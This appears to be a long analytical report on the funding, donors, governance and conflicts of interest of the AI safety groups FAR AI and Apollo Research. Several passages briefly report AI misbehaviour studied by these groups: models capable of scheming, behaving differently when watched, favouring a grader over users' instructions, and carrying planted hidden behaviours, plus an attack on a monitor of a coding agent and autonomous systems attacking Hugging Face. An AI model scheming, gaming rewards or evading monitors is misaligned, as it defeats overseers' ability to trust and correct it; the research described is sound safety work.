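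| Tallinn pays, per outside dollar | Outside money FAR AI needs to claim the full $719,000 |
|---|---|
| $0.50 | $1,438,000 |
| $1 | $719,000 |
| $3 | about $240,000 |

Applicants could choose to take some or all of their money in this form. Those who did got a boost from SFF's algorithm, which accounted for the outside donations a pledge might attract. FAR AI may therefore have received a larger recommendation than it would have without conditions.

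SFF wants the pledges to make recipients less dependent on any one donor, and they work well when a recipient has to find new supporters. But if money from Coefficient Giving counts as an outside donation, FAR AI could have claimed its whole pledge without finding a new donor.

In 2024, SFF's main panel had accounted for most of FAR AI's money. In 2025, it accounted for only $63,000 of the recommendation, and the two smaller panels together for $180,000. The other $676,000 came from the simulated evaluator, which averages everyone's estimates. No other applicant on the list got as much from it.

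For example, suppose three evaluators each rate a different favourite at 9, the other two evaluators' favourites at 1, and FAR AI at 5. Each evaluator will fund their favourite first, and may have little left for FAR AI. But each favourite averages only (9 + 1 + 1) / 3, or about 3.7, below FAR AI's 5, so the simulated evaluator will fund FAR AI first. The actual ratings are private, but FAR AI was probably a respectable second choice for many of the evaluators and the first choice of few.

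### The AI Safety Fund

Both FAR AI and Apollo received grants from the AI Safety Fund in 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a round of more than $5 million for 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals. The average grant was therefore around $460,000 or somewhat more. Other recipients included the University of Toronto, the California Institute of Technology and the biosecurity group SecureBio.

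Apollo's project was to build "black box" monitors for scheming. These monitors check only what an AI agent writes and does, without access to the model's inner workings. Apollo's product Watcher does a similar job, so the grant may have paid for some of the research behind it.

FAR AI's project is titled "Quantifying the Safety-Adversary Gap in Large Language Models". It probably compares how safely a model behaves in normal use with what an attacker can make it do. That would follow naturally from FAR AI's attacks on KataGo.

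The fund began in late 2023 with over $10 million. Its corporate backers were Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Its philanthropic backers included Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation.

Two of FAR AI's five principal supporters overlap with a third, the AI Safety Fund. Tallinn supports FAR AI through SFF and the fund, while Schmidt Sciences supports it both directly and through the fund. The Packard Foundation, another donor to the fund, had already given FAR AI $300,000 in 2024, according to Grantable's *Far Ai Inc*, which collects grant records from American tax filings. The fund's new money for FAR AI therefore came mainly from the four companies and perhaps the McGovern Foundation.

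Taking money from AI companies is awkward for organisations that test those companies' models, and especially for Apollo, whose policy rules out grants from companies it evaluates. A grant from a shared fund is less direct. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, managed the fund when the call for these proposals went out in late 2024, but it announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, now runs the fund, so there is less separation between the companies and the grant recipients.

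Neither organisation is likely to soften its findings for a grant of this size. The fund is also unlikely to become a major long-term backer, since it started with little more than $10 million and had already paid for an earlier group of projects. The Frontier Model Forum plans to spend what is left on narrow projects that address urgent problems.

### How much came from Coefficient Giving

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt, funds a FAR AI research project on deception and disinformation by AI systems, which it lists under its AI Safety Science programme. It also supports FAR AI through a fellowship for Adam Gleave. According to *Adam Gleave Named Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Early Career Fellow* (2025), he is one of 28 fellows who share more than $18 million, an average of about $640,000 each. His team will build models with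 hidden behaviours, then develop tools to find and remove them.

These averages allow a rough estimate of what Coefficient Giving contributed. Suppose that FAR AI did far better than most recipients:

- its AI Safety Fund grant was four times the average, or $1.8 million;
- Gleave's fellowship was also four times the average, or $2.6 million;
- FAR AI received $1 million from Schmidt Sciences' AI Safety Science programme, a tenth of the programme's $10 million launch budget;
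- FAR AI claimed all $919,000 from SFF.

That comes to $6.3 million. At least $23.7 million would have to come from Coefficient Giving, CSET and any supporters that FAR AI didn't name. CSET is a policy research centre at Georgetown University that itself depends on grants, so it is unlikely to have provided much. Coefficient Giving therefore very probably committed well over half of the $30 million, and perhaps more than three-quarters.

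Even CSET may not be a funding source fully separate from Open Philanthropy, which paid for most of CSET's launch in 2019 and may also have supplied some of the money that CSET gives to others.

| Supporter | Whose money it distributes | Likely size of its support for FAR AI in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | Most of the $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | Probably $1 million or so |
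| SFF | Jaan Tallinn | $919,000, mostly conditional |
| AI Safety Fund | Four AI companies, Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and other foundations | Probably around $500,000 |
| CSET | Its own donors, including Open Philanthropy | Unknown, probably small |

The number of funders says little about how much an organisation depends on the largest. Economists have a simple way to combine the two, which they use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the shares that each donor gives, the effective number of donors is

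1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²).

The effective number of donors is 1 divided by the sum of their squared shares of funding. Five donors who each give 20 percent count as five. If one gives 80 percent and the other four give 5 percent each, the result is 1 / 0.65, or about 1.5. FAR AI's five supporters are probably much closer to the second case. Losing one of the smaller ones would be a nuisance, but losing Coefficient Giving would force FAR AI to abandon most of its expansion.

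Schmidt Sciences, SFF and the AI Safety Fund are smaller funders, but each had its own reasons for choosing FAR AI, so their grants give some evidence that its work appeals to people outside Coefficient Giving. A foundation that already knows FAR AI could also increase its support more quickly than a new funder could start giving.

FAR AI will have more funders to apply to in future. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 total. For 2026, Macroscopic Ventures planned to donate $100 million and SFF planned to give $20 million to $40 million. FAR AI received 2.7 percent of SFF's 2025 recommendations. The same share in 2026 would be between $500,000 and $1.1 million, which would do little to reduce FAR AI's dependence on Coefficient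 Giving.

### Familiar donors under other names

FAR AI's funding is less varied than it appears in tax filings. The organization became a separate charity in October 2022, and Grantable counts 14 grantmakers that gave it $31.5 million between 2022 and 2025. The two largest were National Philanthropic Trust, which gave $14.6 million, and Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which gave $10.8 million. FAR AI mentions neither in its announcement.

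Both organisations manage *donor-advised funds*. A donor pays money into an account at a charity, usually gets a tax deduction straight away, and later advises the charity on where to send the money. Because the charity legally owns the money, its name appears on the tax filing instead of the donor's.

National Philanthropic Trust recorded a payment of $14,420,253 to FAR AI in 2025. The money very likely came from Open Philanthropy, because the amount is exactly the sum of two Open Philanthropy grants, one of $12,000,000 for FAR AI's own grantmaking and one of $2,420,253 over two years for communications and outreach, which Good Ventures lists.

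Some older payments also match other funders' grants. Silicon Valley Community Foundation gave FAR AI $625,000 in 2022, the same amount as Open Philanthropy's first general support grant. Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, paid $524,000 that year, the same amount SFF had recommended. The money almost certainly came from Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn, so counting the names in the filings would overstate the number of donors.

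Grantable lists four payments to FAR AI for 2025, totaling $15.4 million, with 98 percent from National Philanthropic Trust and Good Ventures Foundation. That share overstates FAR AI's dependence on the two, because tax filings appear late and other donors' payments may be missing. FAR AI also can't spend the $12 million on its own research. The other two payments were $196,240 from Effective Ventures, the long-time host of the Long-Term Future Fund, and $100,000 from the John and Daria Barry Foundation, which isn't one of the field's usual donors.

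The filings also show that in 2023 Manifold for Charity, the organisation behind Manifund, gave FAR AI $400,100 from Manifund's donors for computing and other costs of Ethan Perez's research. Counting this grant and the $12 million raises Open Philanthropy's share of FAR AI's published grants up to the end of 2024 to about 80 percent.

The $12 million appears in a 2025 filing, but Longterm Wiki's *FAR AI — AI Safety Regranting* dates the award to June 2024, so it probably isn't part of the $30 million that FAR AI raised in 2025. FAR AI uses the award to fund academics and independent researchers nominated by established experts, according to its page *Grantmaking*. One recipient, Nicholas Tomlin of Berkeley, studies how to explain the decisions of superhuman chess and Go programs. His grant came from FAR AI, which got the money from Open Philanthropy.

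That grant helps explain why FAR AI's revenue tripled, from $8.1 million in 2023 to $24.3 million in 2024, according to Siviq. American charities normally record a firm multi-year pledge as revenue in the year it is made. At the end of 2024 FAR AI had net assets of $22.5 million, or more than two and a half years' spending. Even if none of the $12 million for outside researchers had been spent, the other $10.5 million would have covered more than a year, though donors had also reserved some of that for particular projects.

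### Government contracts and paid work for AI companies

The European Commission is a more clearly independent source of income. In May 2025, it invited bids for €9 million of technical help in assessing serious risks from AI, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). It divided the work into six lots, on subjects such as cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI systems. FAR AI leads the group that won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

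*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* describes the consortium's work for the EU's AI Office, which helps enforce the AI Act. The consortium will work out how people could use AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, develop tests for those scenarios, and assess leading models. FAR AI says it contributes safety research and red-teaming, while SecureBio assesses biological threats and SaferAI models risks.

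The contract is small compared with $30 million. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, a LessWrong post that encouraged safety groups to bid, gives €1.8 million as the value of this lot. FAR AI must share that with SecureBio, SaferAI and several others, including the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and Nemesys Insights (SecureBio, 2026). It must also do the work the Commission is paying for, so the contract gives FAR AI much less freedom to pursue its own plans than a general support grant of the same size would.

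Most of FAR AI's partners in Brussels rely on some of the same donors. SFF recommended grants to SecureBio, SaferAI and GovAI in the same 2025 round as FAR AI, and SecureBio and Nemesys Insights won money from the AI Safety Fund alongside FAR AI. European taxpayers are a new source of funding for this group, but the Commission chose its advisers from a fairly small circle.

FAR AI also earns money by advising AI companies and testing their models. According to its page *We are committed to transparency*, it charges companies market rates where practical, so that charitable donations don't subsidise them, and may work free of charge for governments and nonprofits. It keeps the right to publish findings that don't reveal confidential information, and says it has turned down contracts that would have restricted that right. But confidentiality agreements often prevent it from discussing its tests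 of unreleased models.

The strictest rule caps income from for-profit AI developers at 10 percent of FAR AI's annual revenue. The cap includes money from charities acting on a developer's behalf, so it might cover the AI Safety Fund now that an industry association manages it. FAR AI also promises to disclose what fraction of its revenue comes from consulting for these companies, but the policy page doesn't give the figure.

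A cap like this protects FAR AI, which could lose all its corporate customers and still pay most of its bills. But it allows more corporate income in a year when donors promise large sums. Ten percent of FAR AI's 2024 revenue was $2.4 million, which would have covered 28 percent of that year's spending.

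## Apollo Research's change from grant-funded project to company

Apollo Research made sales to AI developers part of its plan for growth, while FAR AI limits its income from them to a tenth of its revenue. In January 2026, Apollo announced that it was leaving Rethink Priorities, the charity that had hosted it since 2023, to become a public benefit corporation (PBC) with venture investors. It argued mainly that demand for its work was growing faster than a nonprofit could handle.

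### Demand from governments and AI companies

Apollo found its first paying clients within a year of its launch. By May 2024 it had two commercial contracts and money from seven philanthropic sources, according to Apollo Research (2024). One client was Britain's AI Safety Institute, which wanted tests for deception. Apollo had also looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for customising models, and had advised an unnamed AI company on part of its *responsible scaling policy*, in which a developer promises stricter precautions as its models become more capable. That makes three pieces of work but only two contracts, so Apollo may have done one of them free or as part of a larger agreement.

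The British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Creating suites of tasks (‘evals’)* records a contract worth £155,011.76 (about $195,000 at the time), which the department concluded with Rethink Priorities on 15 February 2024. The record doesn't mention Apollo, and Rethink Priorities hosted other projects, but the subject and timing fit Apollo's work well. The department held no competition because, it said, only Rethink Priorities could supply the service. The contract was worth roughly what Apollo expected one technical employee to cost for a year. Three months after it was concluded, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant eleven times as large.

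Apollo's results then gave AI companies a reason to want more testing. In late 2024 it tested OpenAI's o1 model before release, and found in a wider study that several leading models were capable of scheming. Apollo had sorted the arguments a developer might make for a model's safety into three: it can't scheme, it couldn't do serious harm by scheming, or the developer's controls would keep it in check. After the study, Apollo no longer thought the first argument could hold in general. A developer would need evidence for one of the other two, which takes more work. Apollo also recommended monitoring the written reasoning of the most capable models, and a monitor later became its first product.

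By December 2024 Apollo was expanding its work with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and starting to work with Amazon and Microsoft. Apollo writes that it ran evaluations for "all major labs" in 2025 but doesn't name them.

OpenAI also did research jointly with Apollo. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports behaviour consistent with scheming in controlled tests of leading models, and an early method for reducing it. A later joint project showed that models' awareness of being tested or watched affects how they behave. Another, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), appears in Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. It concerned reinforcement learning, in which a grader rewards a model for good results. As this training went on, models could increasingly favour the grader's preferences over users' instructions or the stated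 wishes of OpenAI's leaders. Outsiders can't easily do such a study alone because it requires copies of a model from different stages of its training, which normally only the developer has.

It isn't clear how much of this work OpenAI paid for. Apollo Research had income from AI companies in 2024 but didn't say which ones or how much they paid. It generally charges a market rate, so its tests of new models probably bring in money, while the joint research may not.

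### The terms of the conversion

In 2023 Apollo said its legal form would depend on how much philanthropic money was available and whether it could find a product that made AI safer. By 2026 it could argue for becoming a company on both grounds. At the end of 2024 it still had no large recurring donor, and its leaders were spending much of their time on fundraising. Some websites that collect grant data list a 2025 grant to Apollo from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), but Apollo isn't on SFF's own list, which covers most of that round. That list does include $548,000 for METR, the testing group formerly called ARC Evals.

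Apollo could have moved its staff and research from Rethink Priorities to the Apollo Research AI Foundation, which already had American nonprofit status. Because it set up a company instead, it had to transfer assets from a charity to private owners, which American law allows only if the charity gets fair value in return.

Apollo Research says it hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property that the company wanted, then bought the property from the nonprofit at that value. Apollo's announcement omits the firm's name, the price and a list of what the company bought.

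The price determines who gained from the sale. If it was too low, the new shareholders got something that donors had paid for. An outside valuation makes this less likely, but a young research group has few sales to base one on. The nonprofit also could not sell some of what made Apollo worth investing in, above all the skill of its staff, who could change employers. If the company paid in cash, the nonprofit gets no share of any later success. Apollo's donors had given at least $5.2 million by the end of 2024, at a stage when an investor would have received shares. Apollo says it had always been open with its funders about a possible change.

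To build its product, Apollo raised a *seed round*, a young company's first substantial sale of shares to outside investors. 50Y, an American venture capital firm, led the round. The other investors were Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, Common Metal, SAIF, Ocean Investment, Progress Fund and three individuals: Srikar Varadaraj, Sarah Meyohas and Bryan Johnson. The round was oversubscribed, meaning that investors offered more money than Apollo wanted to take, so Apollo could probably choose among them. The announcement doesn't give the size of the round or the company's valuation, so outsiders can't work out how much of Apollo the investors own.

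A separate team builds the product. It began with tools for monitoring and controlling coding agents, which became Watcher. Apollo planned to offer these tools first to companies that build or use the most advanced agents, then to a broader market. In a 2026 hiring notice, Apollo advertised for a product engineering manager and three kinds of engineer, including a "forward deployed" engineer, who usually works alongside customers. Apollo Research's *From Research to Product* also mentions pilot projects with Anthropic and OpenAI. In the OpenAI pilot, Apollo attacked a system that reviews a coding agent's actions, and it is now helping OpenAI deal with the weaknesses it found.

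Apollo still wanted donations, and expected them to fund part of its governance work and some of its research. According to Apollo, its governance team studies loss of control over AI, AI companies' internal use of their own models, and the automation of AI research. Companies can get grants too, including from SFF, whose 2025 list includes two other PBCs, Seldon Labs and Ulyssean.

Donors can't easily avoid supporting Apollo's commercial side, however, because the product team's job is to turn Apollo's research into products. For example, the team could use the research on monitors that the AI Safety Fund funded with a 2025 grant. This is less of a problem if Apollo publishes the research, because its competitors and the AI companies can then use it too.

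In January, Apollo hadn't decided what would happen to the nonprofit. It aimed to spend the nonprofit's remaining money in line with its mission, for example on developing the field of evaluations, the science of scheming, or policy on loss of control. The company works on all three, so the nonprofit could end up funding it. Someone acting for the nonprofit would then have to judge whether the company was the best recipient.

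### The mission seats

Apollo reserved two board seats for *mission directors*, who must be independent of the company and its funders. One is the third seat on the current board of three, and the other is a sixth seat that will exist only if the board grows to six. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, who had been an official adviser to Apollo since 2024.

Mission directors' special mandate lets them put the mission ahead of other considerations. For example, a mission director could vote against a profitable product that would do little for safety and would take researchers away from their work, without worrying about the lost profit. An ordinary director must also consider the shareholders, so could vote for the product in good conscience.

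Like other directors, mission directors can normally see internal information, question executives and, as a last resort, resign in public. But Apollo's announcement doesn't mention a veto, any special voting rule, or who appoints them or can remove them.

A takeover bid would test these seats. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its outside assessors, for over $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. Suppose an AI company whose models Apollo tests offers to buy Apollo, each director has one vote, and a proposal needs more than half the votes to pass.

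On the present board, Kokotajlo votes against the sale and the other two members vote for it, so the board approves it two to one. If he persuades one of them to change sides, the sale fails two to one.

On a board of six, two mission directors could not block a sale alone, because the other four could pass it by four votes to two. With one ally they could block it, since a proposal fails if the vote is tied at three each. To pass a proposal of their own, such as a ban on selling Apollo to any company it tests, they would need two allies.

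The board would probably pass through four and five members on the way to six, and Kokotajlo would still be the only mission director:

| Board size | Mission directors | Other directors | Allies needed to block a proposal | Allies needed to pass one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Kokotajlo would be weakest on a board of five, where he would need to persuade two colleagues to block a decision. He couldn't prevent a meeting by staying away, because the usual American rules require only a majority of directors to be present, and the other directors form a majority at every board size in the table.

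A sale would normally need the shareholders' approval too, but they would receive the proceeds. Apollo's policy against taking investment from companies it evaluates would also be an obstacle, though the majority that wanted to sell could presumably change it first. Apollo said in January that it was still working on further safeguards.

Apollo Research's website lists its staff, directors and advisers but labels only Kokotajlo as a board member, so the list doesn't show who has the other two votes. Start-ups often give those seats to a founder and the lead investor. If Apollo did the same, Marius Hobbhahn would have the deciding vote whenever Kokotajlo and the investor disagreed.

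### Scale and incentives

Apollo gave three main reasons for becoming a company. Demand for its research and evaluations was growing, and it thought this demand would be hard to meet as a nonprofit. It also thought safety research and tools were so far behind the risks that the field needed to work on a much larger scale, which would be easier for a PBC. And it expected AI safety to become a large market as companies used AI throughout the economy.

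These reasons are more convincing for Watcher than for evaluations. METR, a nonprofit, had revenue of $13.6 million in 2024 and spent $8.2 million, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. FAR AI had reached about Apollo's size by mid-2026 and was still a charity. A nonprofit evaluator can evidently grow at least this large, although Apollo had trouble finding donors to support that growth. Watcher is software for a wide market, so Apollo has to build it before most customers pay, keep it running and compete with technology companies for engineers. A charity can't sell shares to fund that work, though it may sell the software.

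The change also carries the risk of the "perverse incentives" that Apollo Research itself warned of in 2023. By becoming a PBC, it kept its promise from that year to avoid any legal duty to maximise profit. It had also promised to choose its investors carefully. It says its current investors understand and support its mission, but only their later conduct can show whether it chose well.

Those promises were about pressure from shareholders, but customers can apply pressure too. Apollo wants to sell its monitoring tools to companies at the frontier of building AI agents, including some whose models it tests. If it evaluates a model harshly, it might therefore lose a software sale as well as the next evaluation. Financial auditors had a similar problem. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, the United States banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies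 they audit. Apollo says in its principles for embedded evaluations that it draws on auditing practice in other industries, so it seems fair to ask whether it should avoid selling monitoring tools to companies whose models it tests.

Apollo also has a financial interest in its policy advice. In January it said it intended to "build out and shape" the market for AI safety. Its researchers argue that outsiders should assess how AI companies train their models, and a law requiring such assessments would bring Apollo business. But the opinion came before the financial interest, since Apollo was already offering to help governments draft auditing rules in 2023, when it had no shareholders.

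Had Apollo stayed a charity, it would have had no investors, but much of the other pressure on its independence would have remained. Even an evaluator that charges nothing needs an AI company's permission to examine its unreleased models, and the company can choose a more agreeable evaluator next time.

### The pilot at OpenAI

AI companies again changed what they wanted from evaluators in September 2026. After OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, the leading companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside them with the kind of access employees have. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage inside a company long before its release, and the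 danger depends partly on the company's procedures, which an evaluator can't see from outside.

Apollo's four-month pilot at OpenAI followed in November. Six people working for four months is two person-years, or about $400,000 at Apollo's 2023 estimate of staff costs. Under its usual policy, Apollo would charge for this work, but it's unclear whether OpenAI is paying.

Researchers elsewhere criticised the terms. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and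 that it expects the arrangements to deepen over time.

These complaints are about access, and a charity could have accepted the same terms. But Apollo went ahead even though it had said the terms fell short of its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation. It may have thought limited access was better than none, or it may have wanted to keep an important client.

Apollo has at least been willing to criticise OpenAI in public. Alex Meinke, its head of research, complained that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). A company that mainly wanted to please its client would probably have kept quiet. But complaining about access is easier than publishing a damaging finding, so the two reports Apollo plans will be better evidence of its independence. If OpenAI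 refuses to confirm something Apollo learned from OpenAI's employees, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

The other assessors' experience suggests that Apollo's investors had little influence on the narrow terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Transluce, a nonprofit, also said that it had less access than an employee.

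## Ties to funders, effective altruism and other safety groups

The four outside assessors at OpenAI are Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, and all have some connection to the people who started Apollo or FAR AI. Adam Gleave, FAR AI's chief executive, is on METR's board, and Lee Sharkey, one of Apollo's founders, works at Goodfire. Jacob Steinhardt, the Berkeley professor whose laboratory tried out FAR AI's engineers in 2022, co-founded Transluce. The overlap may simply be because OpenAI had few experienced evaluators to choose from.

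### Adam Gleave's grants and board seats

Before he ran FAR AI, Gleave helped run the Long-Term Future Fund. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), a report on 27 grants worth about $1.65 million, lists Gleave, Asya Bergal and Oliver Habryka as the fund's three regular managers. Evan Hubinger was a guest manager, and he later mentored Marius Hobbhahn and directed $100,000 to Apollo through Manifund.

Several recipients also played a part in the history of the two organisations. Rethink Priorities, which later sponsored Apollo, received $70,000. AI Safety Camp, where Hobbhahn did a project, received $85,000. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Gleave was a doctoral student, received $48,000 to hire engineers for its researchers, similar to the support FAR AI offered a year later. Managers could step aside when they had a conflict of interest, as Hubinger did in the vote on a researcher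 he was working with.

Gleave wrote the case for a grant of up to $200,000 to David Krueger's new laboratory at Cambridge. He thought CHAI was the only university group with enough people working on technical safety, and he wanted more such groups. The next year, Krueger's laboratory was one of two to try out FAR AI's engineers.

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers thought the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) would probably want to support Krueger too, so they agreed with SFF that the first $120,000 of any SFF grant to him would go back to the Long-Term Future Fund. They were also asking SFF for $1 million to $1.5 million for their own fund. Arrangements like these prevent two funders from paying for the same thing, but they also mean that the field's funders may not decide independently even when their money comes from different sources.

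Gleave left the fund in January 2022, the month he says he started at FAR AI, so he didn't spend long as both grantmaker and applicant. In his biography, Gleave lists three outside boards: METR, the Safe AI Forum and the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA).

LISA is a shared office for AI safety groups that opened in September 2023, with Apollo among its early tenants. *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*, by Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, names Hobbhahn as one of five advisers who help decide which groups may join. The Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD* lists Gleave, FAR AI's chief executive, as one of LISA's six trustees, along with Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS. If Apollo still rents space there, Gleave is partly responsible for its landlord. Open Philanthropy, a donor to both Apollo and FAR AI, also granted LISA about $1.65 million, according to its *London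 Initiative for Safe AI* (2025).

The board seat at METR matters more, because METR, Apollo and FAR AI all test AI models for developers. In 2023 Apollo Research argued that the world would benefit from "multiple somewhat uncorrelated evaluation teams", even if Apollo was otherwise no different from METR's predecessor. A director who also runs another evaluator makes the teams slightly less independent, though boards rarely choose which experiments to run.

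### Daniel Kokotajlo and the other advisers

Daniel Kokotajlo, the first of the mission directors meant to protect Apollo's purpose, was one of SFF's six evaluators in the first half of 2023, while he was working at OpenAI. That round's recommendations included about $3.1 million for FAR AI and its office and $3.2 million for METR's predecessor, but nothing for Apollo, which launched at the end of May.

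Kokotajlo's rating of FAR AI isn't public, so he may have wanted to give it a lot of money or none. Evaluators can publicly disown a grant, but according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, none did in that round.

Apollo Research says that mission directors must be independent of its funders, but doesn't say whether "funders" includes past donors. Jaan Tallinn isn't among the investors Apollo has named, but he has given it money. SFF's 2024 round, which Tallinn paid for, supported both Apollo and the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo runs.

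This tie probably does little harm. A mission director's job is to resist commercial pressure, and a donor worried about catastrophe is more likely to strengthen that resistance than weaken it. Kokotajlo also resigned from OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly, so he is unlikely to be lenient with Apollo's most frequent client. He is less likely to notice a mistaken belief that he shares with Apollo and its donors.

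Owain Evans, another of Apollo's early advisers, was Mikita Balesni's mentor at MATS. Many of these people seem to have met at training programmes. SERI MATS (2023) advertised fifteen mentors for that summer, including Sharkey, Evans, Kokotajlo, Hubinger and Ethan Perez, whose project became FAR AI.

FAR AI's outside ties are mostly to Berkeley. *Meet the people behind FAR.AI* lists five board members. Two are executives, Gleave and Karl Berzins, and the other three are Sawyer Bernath, Bri Treece and Lawrence Chan, who has worked at METR. The only listed adviser is Mark Nitzberg, CHAI's executive director. Bernath ran the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) in 2022, when the Fund for Alignment Research presented itself as an alternative to it. Gleave asked for a review of the comparison before publishing it, and the reviewer approved it and welcomed the new organisation.

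### Who invested in Apollo

Apollo named ten investors in January 2026. At least three have ties to AI safety, and one of those has clear roots in effective altruism.

| Investor | Background | Ties to AI safety or effective altruism |
|---|---|---|
| 50Y (lead investor) | Venture capital | None known |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Nonprofit that makes grants and investments | Roots in effective altruism |
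| Juniper Ventures | Venture capital for AI assurance | One partner founded a safety research group |
| SAIF | Venture capital for AI safety | Founder mentors at MATS |
| Bryan Johnson | Technology entrepreneur | None known |
| Sarah Meyohas | Artist | None known |
| Common Metal, Ocean Investment, Progress Fund, Srikar Varadaraj | Little public information | Unknown |

According to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*, the nonprofit gave away about $30 million in 2025. It works on conflict between AI systems, the misuse of AI by fanatical or malevolent people, and the welfare of AI systems. David Althaus, whom OnlineInfo.ch (2026) lists as vice-president of its board, co-wrote a 2020 EA Forum essay on the danger from malevolent people. Jonas Vollmer, an investor at Macroscopic, used to work at EA Funds, which includes the Long-Term Future Fund, according to Scene Wiki's *Jonas Vollmer*.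 Macroscopic has also funded the Center on Long-Term Risk, where Kokotajlo once worked.

Juniper's ties are more mixed, spanning both AI safety groups and outside industry. MATS's *Juniper Ventures* describes two partners with business careers and a third, Esben Kran, who founded the safety group Apart Research. Kran also founded Seldon Labs, one of the public benefit corporations that SFF supported in 2025. The venture arm of DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, invested in Juniper's second fund, though that may not be the fund that backed Apollo.

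SAIF is almost certainly the Safe AI Fund. MATS's *Geoff Ralston* describes Ralston, the fund's founder, as a former president of Y Combinator, which trains and invests in start-ups. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Ralston argues that safety and profit need not conflict, although he accepts that some problems need public money and international cooperation. He came to AI safety through Silicon Valley, so Apollo's investors look somewhat more varied than its known donors, and becoming a company may have reduced Apollo's dependence on effective altruism.

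### Shares in Anthropic

Four backers of Apollo or FAR AI also invested in Anthropic, whose models Apollo tests. According to the EA Forum's *Anthropic*, Tallinn led the company's first funding round, which raised $124 million. Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and Macroscopic's predecessor also took part. Tallinn and Moskovitz were the main sources of early grants to Apollo and FAR AI. Schmidt's philanthropy supports FAR AI, and Macroscopic owns part of Apollo.

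This overlap is more serious than a shared board member, because a harsh evaluation could cost a backer money. Apollo's published conflict-of-interest rules don't cover it. Some of the four may have since sold or given away their Anthropic shares, and Apollo's unflattering results for Claude Opus 4 don't suggest that it favours Anthropic.

The overlap could grow, since some donations from Anthropic employees may well go to AI safety groups. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for one effective altruism conference, more than twice as many as from four competing developers combined. Transformer discloses that it receives most of its own funding from Coefficient Giving. Apollo's published rules cover grants from a company it tests, but not gifts from that company's employees.

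### The groups that FAR AI hosted

FAR AI started as a project inside another charity. It soon hosted other groups, including MATS and AI Impacts, at its shared office, FAR.Labs. Rethink Priorities, which was Apollo's sponsor at the time, sent speakers to the office's weekly seminar. Sharing the office gave FAR AI contacts at these groups but no control over them, because tenants keep their own boards and budgets.

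FAR AI had closer ties to the Safe AI Forum, which it fiscally sponsored from 2023. Stuart Russell, Gleave's former PhD supervisor, helped convene the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which the forum runs. In its 2024 round, SFF recommended about 50% more funding for the forum than for FAR AI's own work.

The Safe AI Forum separated from FAR.AI in 2025, after obtaining its own charitable status. *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) says that both sides had always meant the arrangement to be temporary, and that Gleave joined the forum's board in a personal capacity. The forum and the fund that invested in Apollo both use the initials SAIF, but they are different organizations.

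### Where the founders went

Of the four people who led FAR AI in 2022, only Gleave still runs it. Perez works at Anthropic, and Scott Emmons later joined Google DeepMind. FAR AI still lists Claudia Shi as a collaborator but not an employee.

Beren Millidge, who left Apollo within months of its launch, co-founded Zyphra, a company that builds AI models. Sharkey stayed until 2025. MATS's *Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq* describes him as Apollo's former chief strategy officer and now a principal investigator at Goodfire. Tom McGrath, one of Apollo's first official advisers, co-founded Goodfire. Juniper tells applicants that they will "join the likes of Goodfire", which suggests that it has invested in Goodfire as well as Apollo.

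People have also moved between Apollo and FAR AI. Jérémy Scheurer went from FAR AI to Apollo in 2023. Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher, later went from Apollo to FAR AI, but he wasn't on FAR AI's staff list in November 2026.

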